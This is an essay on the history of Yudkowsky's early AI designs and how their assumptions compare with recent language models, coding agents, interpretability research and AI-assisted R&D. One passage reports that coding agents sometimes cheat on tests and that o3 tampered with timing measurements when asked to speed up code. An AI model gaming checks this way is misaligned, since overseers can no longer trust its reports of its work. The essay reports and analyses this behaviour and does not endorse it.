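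With three examples, he looked for what they had in common. He concluded that each was an optimization process, which squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. Suppose that only one in a million possible shapes moves easily through water. An engineer can calculate such a shape. Natural selection can arrive at one by favoring fish that swim with less effort, generation after generation. An Outcome Pump can restart time until a lump of clay happens to fall into it. All three hit a target of the same size. Yudkowsky later measured this in bits, the number of times one must halve the range of possibilities to get down to the target:

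log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits.

This definition doesn't include senses, concepts or thoughts, so LOGI's five levels became one of many ways to steer the future. Yudkowsky later wrote that the 2002 paper was about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence, "though at the time, I thought I was writing about AI".

His new picture of a mind was much barer. Information comes in, a model predicts what each possible action would lead to, and a utility function gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. The mind then chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

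EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the mind takes that action, U(o) is the outcome's utility, and the sum runs over all outcomes.

Suppose a mind runs a paperclip factory. Its model predicts that a small factory would make 1,000 paperclips and leave people with a 99 percent chance of survival, and that turning the whole Earth into a factory would make a trillion paperclips and kill everyone. If the utility function U is 1 when people survive and 0 when they don't, the small factory scores 0.99 and the large one 0. If U is the number of paperclips, the large factory scores a billion times higher than the small one. The model and the reasoning are the same in both cases. Greater intelligence would improve the mind's predictions, but nothing in the formula would make the mind correct its utility function.

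Yudkowsky thought that ordinary talk about an AI's "goals" had hidden this from him. When people imagine a goal, they imagine someone who wants it, and who might judge it unwise or realize that the programmers meant something else. It is much harder to imagine an Outcome Pump doing any of this. In a 2007 blog post, he described a man who uses one to get his mother out of a burning building. If the man specifies only her distance from the building, an explosion that throws her body clear will meet his specification.

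Some readers of the essay thought Yudkowsky had taken the idea too far. A commenter, Roko, objected that human minds don't maximize a utility function, and that having a simple formula for a machine that does was no reason to build one. Another pointed out that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent utility function. Yudkowsky agreed that humans were not utility maximizers but stood by the idea. The general idea that a mind steers the future still holds, because natural selection has no utility function either and still produces eyes. But the objections do weaken the further claim that a mind works like the formula.

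Like LOGI, the formula is also not a blueprint for an AI. A mind can use it only if it can already calculate P(o | a), and making those predictions is most of the work of building an intelligence. LOGI's account of senses and concepts tried to explain how a mind might make them. The insight gave Yudkowsky good reason to deny that an AI needs a humanlike structure, but it did not show that an AI with one would fail.

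### Being the best project is not enough

Understanding optimization also changed how Yudkowsky saw the danger. In 2001 he had recommended Friendly AI as a way to be sure, because if nobody knew whether one design would be Friendly, it made sense to use another that was. He did not think then that he knew a superintelligence could really fill the universe with paperclips. He now concluded that the goal system he had designed in 1997, insofar as it was coherent, would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

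He drew the practical lesson in a companion essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, published on 30 September 2008. The essay is about how a builder should behave, so it doesn't depend on whether LOGI was right about minds. Yudkowsky wrote that he had once seen the future as indestructible. He had accepted that nanotechnology might destroy humanity, but had assumed that if people survived long enough to build a superhuman AI, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even when he began to take Friendliness seriously, he did not really believe that failure was possible.

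Yudkowsky compared his mistake to expecting a grade "on a curve", where the best student passes however weak the class is. If the most careful AI project has a 10 percent chance of getting the goals right and its nearest rival has a 5 percent chance, the careful project is twice as likely to succeed but still has a 90 percent chance of ending in disaster.

A project that pauses for more theoretical work won't necessarily lose to one that doesn't, as people usually object. If the work would raise the careful project's chance of success from 10 to 60 percent, waiting is the better choice unless the rival is more than 91 percent likely to launch first. In 2002, no rival was anywhere near that likely to do so.

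Yudkowsky objected that builders who lack a theory can't know that their chance is 10 percent, and that their ignorance also keeps them from seeing how small the target is. He recalled people answering his warnings by asking how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery. He decided that the only rule that could have saved him in his earlier state of ignorance was not to proceed until he knew positively that the ground was safe.

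The rule is sound advice for someone with no theory, but it is harder to apply to someone who has one, because the essay doesn't say how much evidence would be enough, and inventors can miss mistakes in their own theories.

He also explained why he had not stopped sooner. In his field, people gained respect by writing code, or by saying they would write it as soon as somebody paid them. Anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code" lost respect. There was no recognized position between knowing how to build a general AI and working on something narrower. He had followed the usual practice himself at the end of LOGI, where he offered to start building when the money came.

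### The dates, and what survived

Yudkowsky warned in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once. The dates in the table are therefore approximate.

| Belief | What became of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| An AI should have LOGI's humanlike levels | He gave it up | Between April and late 2002 |
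| A builder may go ahead without an exact theory | He gave it up | Late 2002 |
| Friendliness is a precaution | He came to think that an AI without it would be fatal | Gradually, from about 2000 to late 2002 |
| An AI can improve itself repeatedly | He kept it | He still argued for it in 2008 |
| The institute should build the AI | He kept it for many years | Until about 2013 or later |

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* gives the firmest date, placing Yudkowsky's new view of the 1997 design in late 2002. According to the other essay, this view came with the idea of optimization, so that idea probably dates from late 2002 too. A commenter remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier, and also remembered being relieved when *Creating Friendly AI* came out in "late 2000 or early 2001". The first public version is from April 2001, so this memory isn't exact either. Yudkowsky and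 the commenter may be describing different steps, since Yudkowsky was already taking unfriendly AI seriously in 2001.

In an undated introduction on his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." This covers *Creating Friendly AI* and the main Flare documents but not LOGI, which he circulated in 2002. On the same page, he says he works on AI that rewrites and improves itself. He had dropped his design for this kind of AI, which he called a seed AI, but kept the goal of building one.

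Neither of the 2008 essays mentions Flare, and Yudkowsky does not seem to have published a later verdict on the language by name. His remarks about programming tools did change, though. In July 2001 he told KurzweilAI that current tools for AI were "inadequate". By 2003 he expected to use Java, an ordinary commercial language. He later explained that he had wanted a fast, well-tested language that could use many processors and was not C++. By then he thought that anyone able to write an AI could write it in C, because AI was not a coding problem. That view removes the main reason for Flare, though he never presented it as a criticism of Flare.

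### Looking for programmers, then for theorems

Yudkowsky kept planning to build an AI after late 2002. In April 2003 he was still looking for programmers, and that year he published a long page called "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer". According to Jeff Kaufman's *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), the page divided the work in two. Any really good programmer could do the tasks that were separable from the deep problems of AI, though Yudkowsky warned that there might be few places for "nongeniuses". The rest of the work would need much rarer people. He was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", and he wrote that he meant much of the page to scare people away.

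This was a strange way for an institute with one researcher to recruit. It follows from the view that one mistake by an overconfident colleague could be fatal, and a warning might discourage people who underestimated the work. But it would also discourage able people who doubted themselves, and the institute later found that more than one brilliant person had stayed away for fear of not being good enough.

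The page is hard to reconcile with the story of a sudden halt. Yudkowsky may have put off writing code but still expected to start within a few years. Java would have been a sensible choice on that schedule, which he later laughed at.

Meanwhile, he wrote about rationality, partly to attract the people he needed. He published an introduction to Bayesian reasoning in 2003, and from 2006 he wrote the blog posts that led to LessWrong. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute changed its original mission statement about creating a self-improving AI in 2007.

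His own research moved to the mathematics of self-modification. Edge's short profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* lists as one of his main concerns a "reflective decision theory", a foundation for agents that keep the same preferences while rewriting their own source code. The basic case is easy. An AI that wants to cure diseases will refuse to rewrite itself to want paperclips, because it would then cure fewer diseases.

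It is much harder for the AI to be sure that a rewrite won't change its preferences by accident. Suppose it accepts a new version of itself only after proving that whatever the new version proves is true. Results by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb show that a consistent mathematical system of reasonable strength can't prove this about itself. The AI could therefore approve only successors that reason with a weaker system than its own, so each generation would be able to prove less than the last, when a seed AI needs each generation to prove more. Neither Flare nor LOGI had raised this precise problem about recursive self-improvement.

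The institute as a whole turned to such questions in 2013. It cut back its public outreach and stopped running its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), someone at the institute explained why he had switched from strategy research to technical research at the start of that year. He thought someone had to start making technical progress and nobody else would. He also expected some insights about strategy to come only from working on Friendly AI itself. He said his reasons differed somewhat from Yudkowsky's.

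Yudkowsky had turned to theory, but he still hoped to apply it. He spoke of completing the decision theory, implementing it and running the AI.

### Kaufman's question

In July 2017, Kaufman was talking to machine learning researchers about the risks of superintelligence. One of them had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and cited the 2003 page for programmers, which he said was clearly written by a crank. Kaufman admitted that he had at first taken the page for a parody. The researcher reacted almost as badly to LOGI, but Kaufman felt less able to judge that paper. He noted that the page was 14 years old and asked whether he should consider it when evaluating MIRI in 2017.

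He also wrote to Yudkowsky to ask whether the page had seemed reasonable at the time. He asked whether the case was more like a scientist looking back on a 2003 paper, finding its conclusions weak and saying that science moves on, or like a scientist retracting the paper. Yudkowsky skimmed the page and said it was more like the first.

The reply concerns only the page for programmers, but Kaufman's post also quotes *Goals of Flare* and mentions LOGI, so a reader could easily mistake it for a verdict on all the early work. The reply also conflicts less with the 2008 essays than it seems to, because Yudkowsky's harshest words were about the 1997 goal system, and the page was written after the change of mind that the essays describe. Still, the reply is only weak evidence of what he thought, since he was quickly answering a choice that someone else had framed.

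### Did the self-criticism go far enough?

Yudkowsky was unusually blunt in rejecting work that other people still admired. He said publicly that his own plan would have killed everyone, a harsher criticism than any the Lisp programmers made of Flare. He had never had working code, but he didn't accept that as an excuse because he had fully intended to write it. He also changed what he worked on, although by his own account this lowered his standing in his field. In *Discussion*, a LessWrong thread about his accomplishments, one poster called *Creating Friendly AI* his most brilliant work and complained that nobody knew why he had changed his perspective. The 2008 essays explain much of that change, but they don't identify which of the older book's proposals fail.

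Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that the early errors were part of a pattern in which Yudkowsky made a dramatic and overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career, without obviously learning from the earlier ones. Garfinkel did not think youth excused the errors, because many young people write foolish essays, but very few conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organization to prevent it. He also thought that Yudkowsky's present fear of AI closely resembled his old fear of nanotechnology.

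Garfinkel acknowledged that he had deliberately chosen unfavorable examples and had not tried to balance them with successes. A critic of the post replied that a mixed record is unavoidable for anyone who breaks new ground, since cautious people make no large claims that could turn out wrong. That is a good reason to take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously, but a weaker reason to trust the probabilities he attaches to them, which Garfinkel had questioned.

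Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, wrote that the institute's plan of around 2013, to build a world-altering Friendly AI, was a bad one even given what people knew then. He thought a small team could not find all the hidden flaws in its own work. A careful team would realize this and never launch the AI, making the plan pointless, and launching it anyway would be reckless. Dai also objected that the plan depended on Yudkowsky's own controversial philosophy of morality, would have given a few people enormous power without the world's consent, and encouraged others to join the race. He had been arguing with the institute since 2004, when he suggested that it might do more good by publicizing the dangers of AI and studying ways to increase human intelligence.

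People who replied to Dai disputed several of these points. One argued that the institute had influenced other companies by talking about superhuman AI, not by trying to build it. He also thought that listing the plan's faults did not refute it, because its defenders had always considered it a very bad plan that was less bad than the alternatives. Another, who had spent about a decade around the institute, remembered its main strategy as solving the technical problem, building a research field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. A third, who was unsure of the date, recalled a deliberate switch around 2016 from an AI that would look after the whole future to a limited one that would stabilize the world first. Dai credited Yudkowsky with an unusual ability to change his mind, but thought each change took years and often led to another serious mistake. By 2023, Yudkowsky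 was publicly calling for a halt to the development of advanced AI.

Dai's dilemma exposes a gap in the 2008 essays. Yudkowsky concluded that he was not ready, which implies that he might be one day, but he did not ask whether any small private group could be. His rule against stepping on unproven ground should have raised that question, because it is hard to see who could have checked the proof.

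Yudkowsky also doesn't discuss testing in the essays. He criticizes LOGI for staying too close to the human mind, but not for resting on ideas that nobody had tried in a program. An early experiment such as the lock game could have shown whether LOGI's account of concepts worked. With a few colored objects and a program that couldn't modify itself, it would have put nobody at risk, so his decision to stop before building a dangerous AI was no reason to skip it.

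## The designs' assumptions compared with AI that works

Flare and LOGI rested on assumptions that nobody could test when Yudkowsky wrote them down. AI systems from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on four of them: that an AI needs a special language to work on code, that it improves itself by reading its own source code, that people must design the levels of its mind, and that it can drive its own improvement.

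Most of these systems are large language models, neural networks that learn by predicting what comes next in enormous amounts of text. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and benefits when they appear capable.

### Coding in ordinary languages

A coding agent is a language model that can use a programmer's tools. It searches a project's files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. This resembles the loop of changing, checking and measuring that the institute planned for Flare, but the agent works in existing languages such as Python and C++.

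Anthropic's figures suggest that this works on a large scale. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's coding agent also accounts for 4.5 percent of all public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. The 80 percent figure in the title is self-reported. It measures the amount of code, not its difficulty or value, and an agent may write thirty lines where a person would write ten.

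Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites a test in which an AI receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun the code and confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

Flare's designers expected a young AI to understand almost nothing about code, but a language model has already learned from a vast number of programs, and from manuals and discussions about them. It can also read the comments that an interpreter skips, which removes one of the main reasons for Flare's annotations. A new language would probably be harder for the model to work in at first, because it would have seen few examples.

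The institute had a better case for wanting programs to declare what must stay true. Agents depend heavily on tests and sometimes cheat on them, as Eurisko's heuristics did. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with the timing when asked to make a program faster. The Next Web reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A language that exposed bad changes more reliably would help with that, even though agents can write code without one.

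### Abilities stored in numbers

A seed AI was supposed to understand itself by reading its source code. In a neural network, the source code contains very little of what the system can do. The following function is a single artificial neuron:

```
def neuron(x1, x2, w1, w2, b):
    return w1*x1 + w2*x2 + b > 0
```

Each input is 0 or 1. If w1 and w2 are both 1 and b is −1.5, the neuron switches on only when both inputs are 1. If b is −0.5, it switches on when at least one input is 1. The two neurons run the same code but do different jobs. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion such numbers, called weights, but a programmer can write the code to run such a model in a few hundred lines. An AI that read those lines would learn what arithmetic it does with its weights, but not how it translates French.

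In Yudkowsky's terms, nearly all of a network's knowledge is procedural. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to make some of it readable. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method called the Jacobian lens and tested it on Claude models. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. The lens turns the numbers at one layer into a ranking of words:

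scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h)).

Here h is the list of numbers, and J is the average effect that a small change at this layer has on the final layer. "Norm" rescales the result, W converts it into a score for every token, and "softmax" turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The researchers averaged J over a thousand passages, so the lens shows which tokens a pattern generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

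In one test, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, which showed that the model had used the hidden concept and not just stored it.

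However, the lens can read only a small part of the network. In its basic form it detects only concepts that match a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The readable part accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in any layer's numbers.

The lens also misses some skills. A model continuing a passage with fixed line lengths has to track how many characters it has written, but the count appears in the lens only when someone asks the model about it. Changing the count shown in the lens changes the model's answer to a question about line length, but not where it breaks the line.

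Anthropic invited outside experts to assess the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company. He expected the lens to help suggest hypotheses but also to produce false alarms, and he did not think it would reliably catch everything important.

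Even a good reading would not show an AI which of its billions of weights to change. Gurnee and colleagues used their findings to improve a model, but they did so by training it further. They trained the model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behavior improved in uninterrupted conversations.

Today, the source code that matters most for self-improvement is the code that trains the network. A coding agent can read and edit that code, but running the edited code trains a new model and does not make the agent more capable while it works.

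### Features that training produces

LOGI left concepts to learning but required people to design the senses and work out what each level needed. Training a language model involves much less design of this kind. Suppose the model gives the correct next word a probability of 20 percent. A standard measure of its error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 1.61. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

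new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss ÷ change in weight).

If the probability rises to 21 percent, the loss falls to 1.56. The program repeats this over a huge amount of text. An internal pattern for "spider" helps the model predict sentences about webs, legs and poison, so training tends to strengthen the weights that produce it, even though the procedure contains no instructions about spiders. People still design the network's layers, choose the text and train the model further to act as an assistant.

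The success of language models, which learn from little except tokens, is a problem for LOGI's criticism of AI that works too close to the token level. The criticism still applies to a program made of hand-linked labels. But the order of tokens in human writing contains enough information for a network to build internal representations between the tokens and its answer. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache cite the example of a model trained only on chess games in text notation. Researchers found a representation of the 8-by-8 board inside it, though nobody had given it a sense for boards.

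LOGI proposed that concepts be reusable parts, and Gurnee and colleagues tested something similar. They replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the correct answer for China each time. But in a wider test, such swaps produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the lens does not match its concepts of them closely enough.

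The evidence for imagery is weaker. The researchers told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a crooked painting. Midway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" in several layers and "imagery" in others. This shows that the model can represent one thing while writing another, but LOGI's imagery had to extend down to edges and surfaces, and the lens can return only words. In the same collection of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research suggest that such representations may be more like thinking about something in words than like feeling or perceiving it. Image generators come closer to what LOGI described. They can draw a red lemon with realistic shading, which they learned from examples without anyone writing a rule for it.

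To study deliberation, the researchers gave a model the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, then 42, then the answer, 49, in successively later layers. They also tested 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate concept. For each concept, they replaced the part that the lens could read, about 10 to 15 percent of the whole, with the same part of a different concept.

| Part of the concept they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
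|---|---|
| The readable part | 61% |
| The rest | 28% |
| The rest, with the readable part held fixed | 6% |

This kind of reasoning therefore depended mostly on the small readable part. When the researchers suppressed the strongest readable patterns throughout the middle layers, the model still wrote fluently and classified text well, but in the most severe version it failed almost all the questions with a hidden step. Its performance in mathematics fell less if it could write out its working. Language models handle long problems similarly, by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back. This process resembles LOGI's deliberation more than a single pass through the layers does.

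Gurnee and colleagues compare the readable patterns to a "global workspace". In global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped develop, the brain has many specialized processes that work separately, and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once. The two neuroscientists find it especially interesting that a similar arrangement emerged from training without anyone building it into the network. This is the strongest evidence against the assumption that people must design such a structure.

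They also list large differences from the brain. The brain's workspace sustains its activity through loops, whereas activity in a language model moves through the layers in one direction, although the model feeds its own words back in as it writes. A model also doesn't form lasting memories by changing its connections during a conversation, while LOGI treated memory as a major built-in part of a mind.

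Butlin and colleagues accept that some patterns have a privileged role but do not think the paper proves that these patterns form one connected system. One pattern might be available for arithmetic and another for creative writing, each through its own mechanism. The lens selects patterns by their influence on what the model may output, so their wide effects are not very surprising.

The evidence refutes the claim that someone has to design the internal steps between input and answer. It gives much less support to LOGI's five levels. Gurnee and colleagues divide the layers into three regions: an early one that processes the input, a middle one that holds the workspace and a late one that prepares the output. Even the models' humanlike features may not reflect a general law about minds, because the models learned from text written by humans.

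### Did Yudkowsky dismiss neural networks?

In 2008 blog posts, Yudkowsky argued that a neural network's resemblance to a brain was a bad reason to expect it to be intelligent. He compared people who relied on this resemblance to someone trying to build a flying machine knowing only that birds somehow fly. He also listed running advanced neural networks on powerful computers among the ways people convince themselves they can build an AI without understanding intelligence.

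Critics call Yudkowsky's view that building AI required a deep theory a major wrong prediction, perhaps his most important one. They point out that the Montgolfier brothers wrongly believed smoke made hot-air balloons rise, yet built one that worked by observing what floated and trying again. The critics think AI researchers have done much the same.

His defenders answer that he was attacking a bad argument, not predicting that networks would fail. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", one of the 2008 posts, he replied to someone who admired neural networks because they solved problems in ways nobody understood. He did not deny that they solved problems, but objected that not knowing how your AI works is bad. Some defenders add that he was writing about people who design an AI without understanding it, whereas in modern systems training does most of the designing. Training has no understanding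 either, but makes up for this with enormous amounts of data and computing power.

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The fastest supercomputer of 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator, performed about 3.6 × 10¹³ operations a second, so it would have needed around 280 years. This amount of computation helps explain why the approach looked unpromising when Yudkowsky was writing LOGI, and it supports the defenders' point that building without understanding is inefficient.

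Yudkowsky's posts are most naturally read as predicting that a lack of theory would be a formidable obstacle to making an AI capable, but computing power overcame that obstacle. LOGI had even cited evolution as a precedent for this. His complaint about safety has held up better, since the people who build today's models can still interpret only a small part of them.

### Self-improvement with people in the loop

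AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company rates AI's role in the work from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without people. "Leads" is level 4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

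*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic reached these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Anthropic's use of Claude to rate Claude is a clear weakness, especially since the line between leading and collaborating is a matter of judgment.

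Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls this share the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures how much of the work Claude does, not how fast the models improve. Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

Outside estimates support this. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated, with low confidence, that AI was making the company's staff about 1.55 times as fast, well below the fourfold gain in the title. Research also involves waiting for experiments to run. If staff work and experiments each take half the time, making the staff 1.55 times as fast makes the whole process only about 1.2 times as fast, and even instant staff work would at most double its speed.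 In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that researchers were noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

Later figures from Anthropic also show how much the work depends on people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's AI agents worked more total hours than its employees for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees personally directed were working six times as many hours as those employees. But agents spend about 80 percent of their sessions waiting for human input. If the reported hours include that waiting, the agents were active for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour.

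This looks most like the third of LOGI's four stages, in which the AI does a significant share of the work and programmers supply most of the creativity. The share of tasks rose quickly, from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, but that doesn't establish that each new model makes the next one arrive sooner or improve by more, which a hard takeoff would require.

The public evidence is also too thin to settle the question. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that existing data, mostly from benchmarks, may not reflect automation in real research. They propose tracking measures such as capital's share of research spending. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the available information depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and cautions that an extreme "intelligence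 explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.
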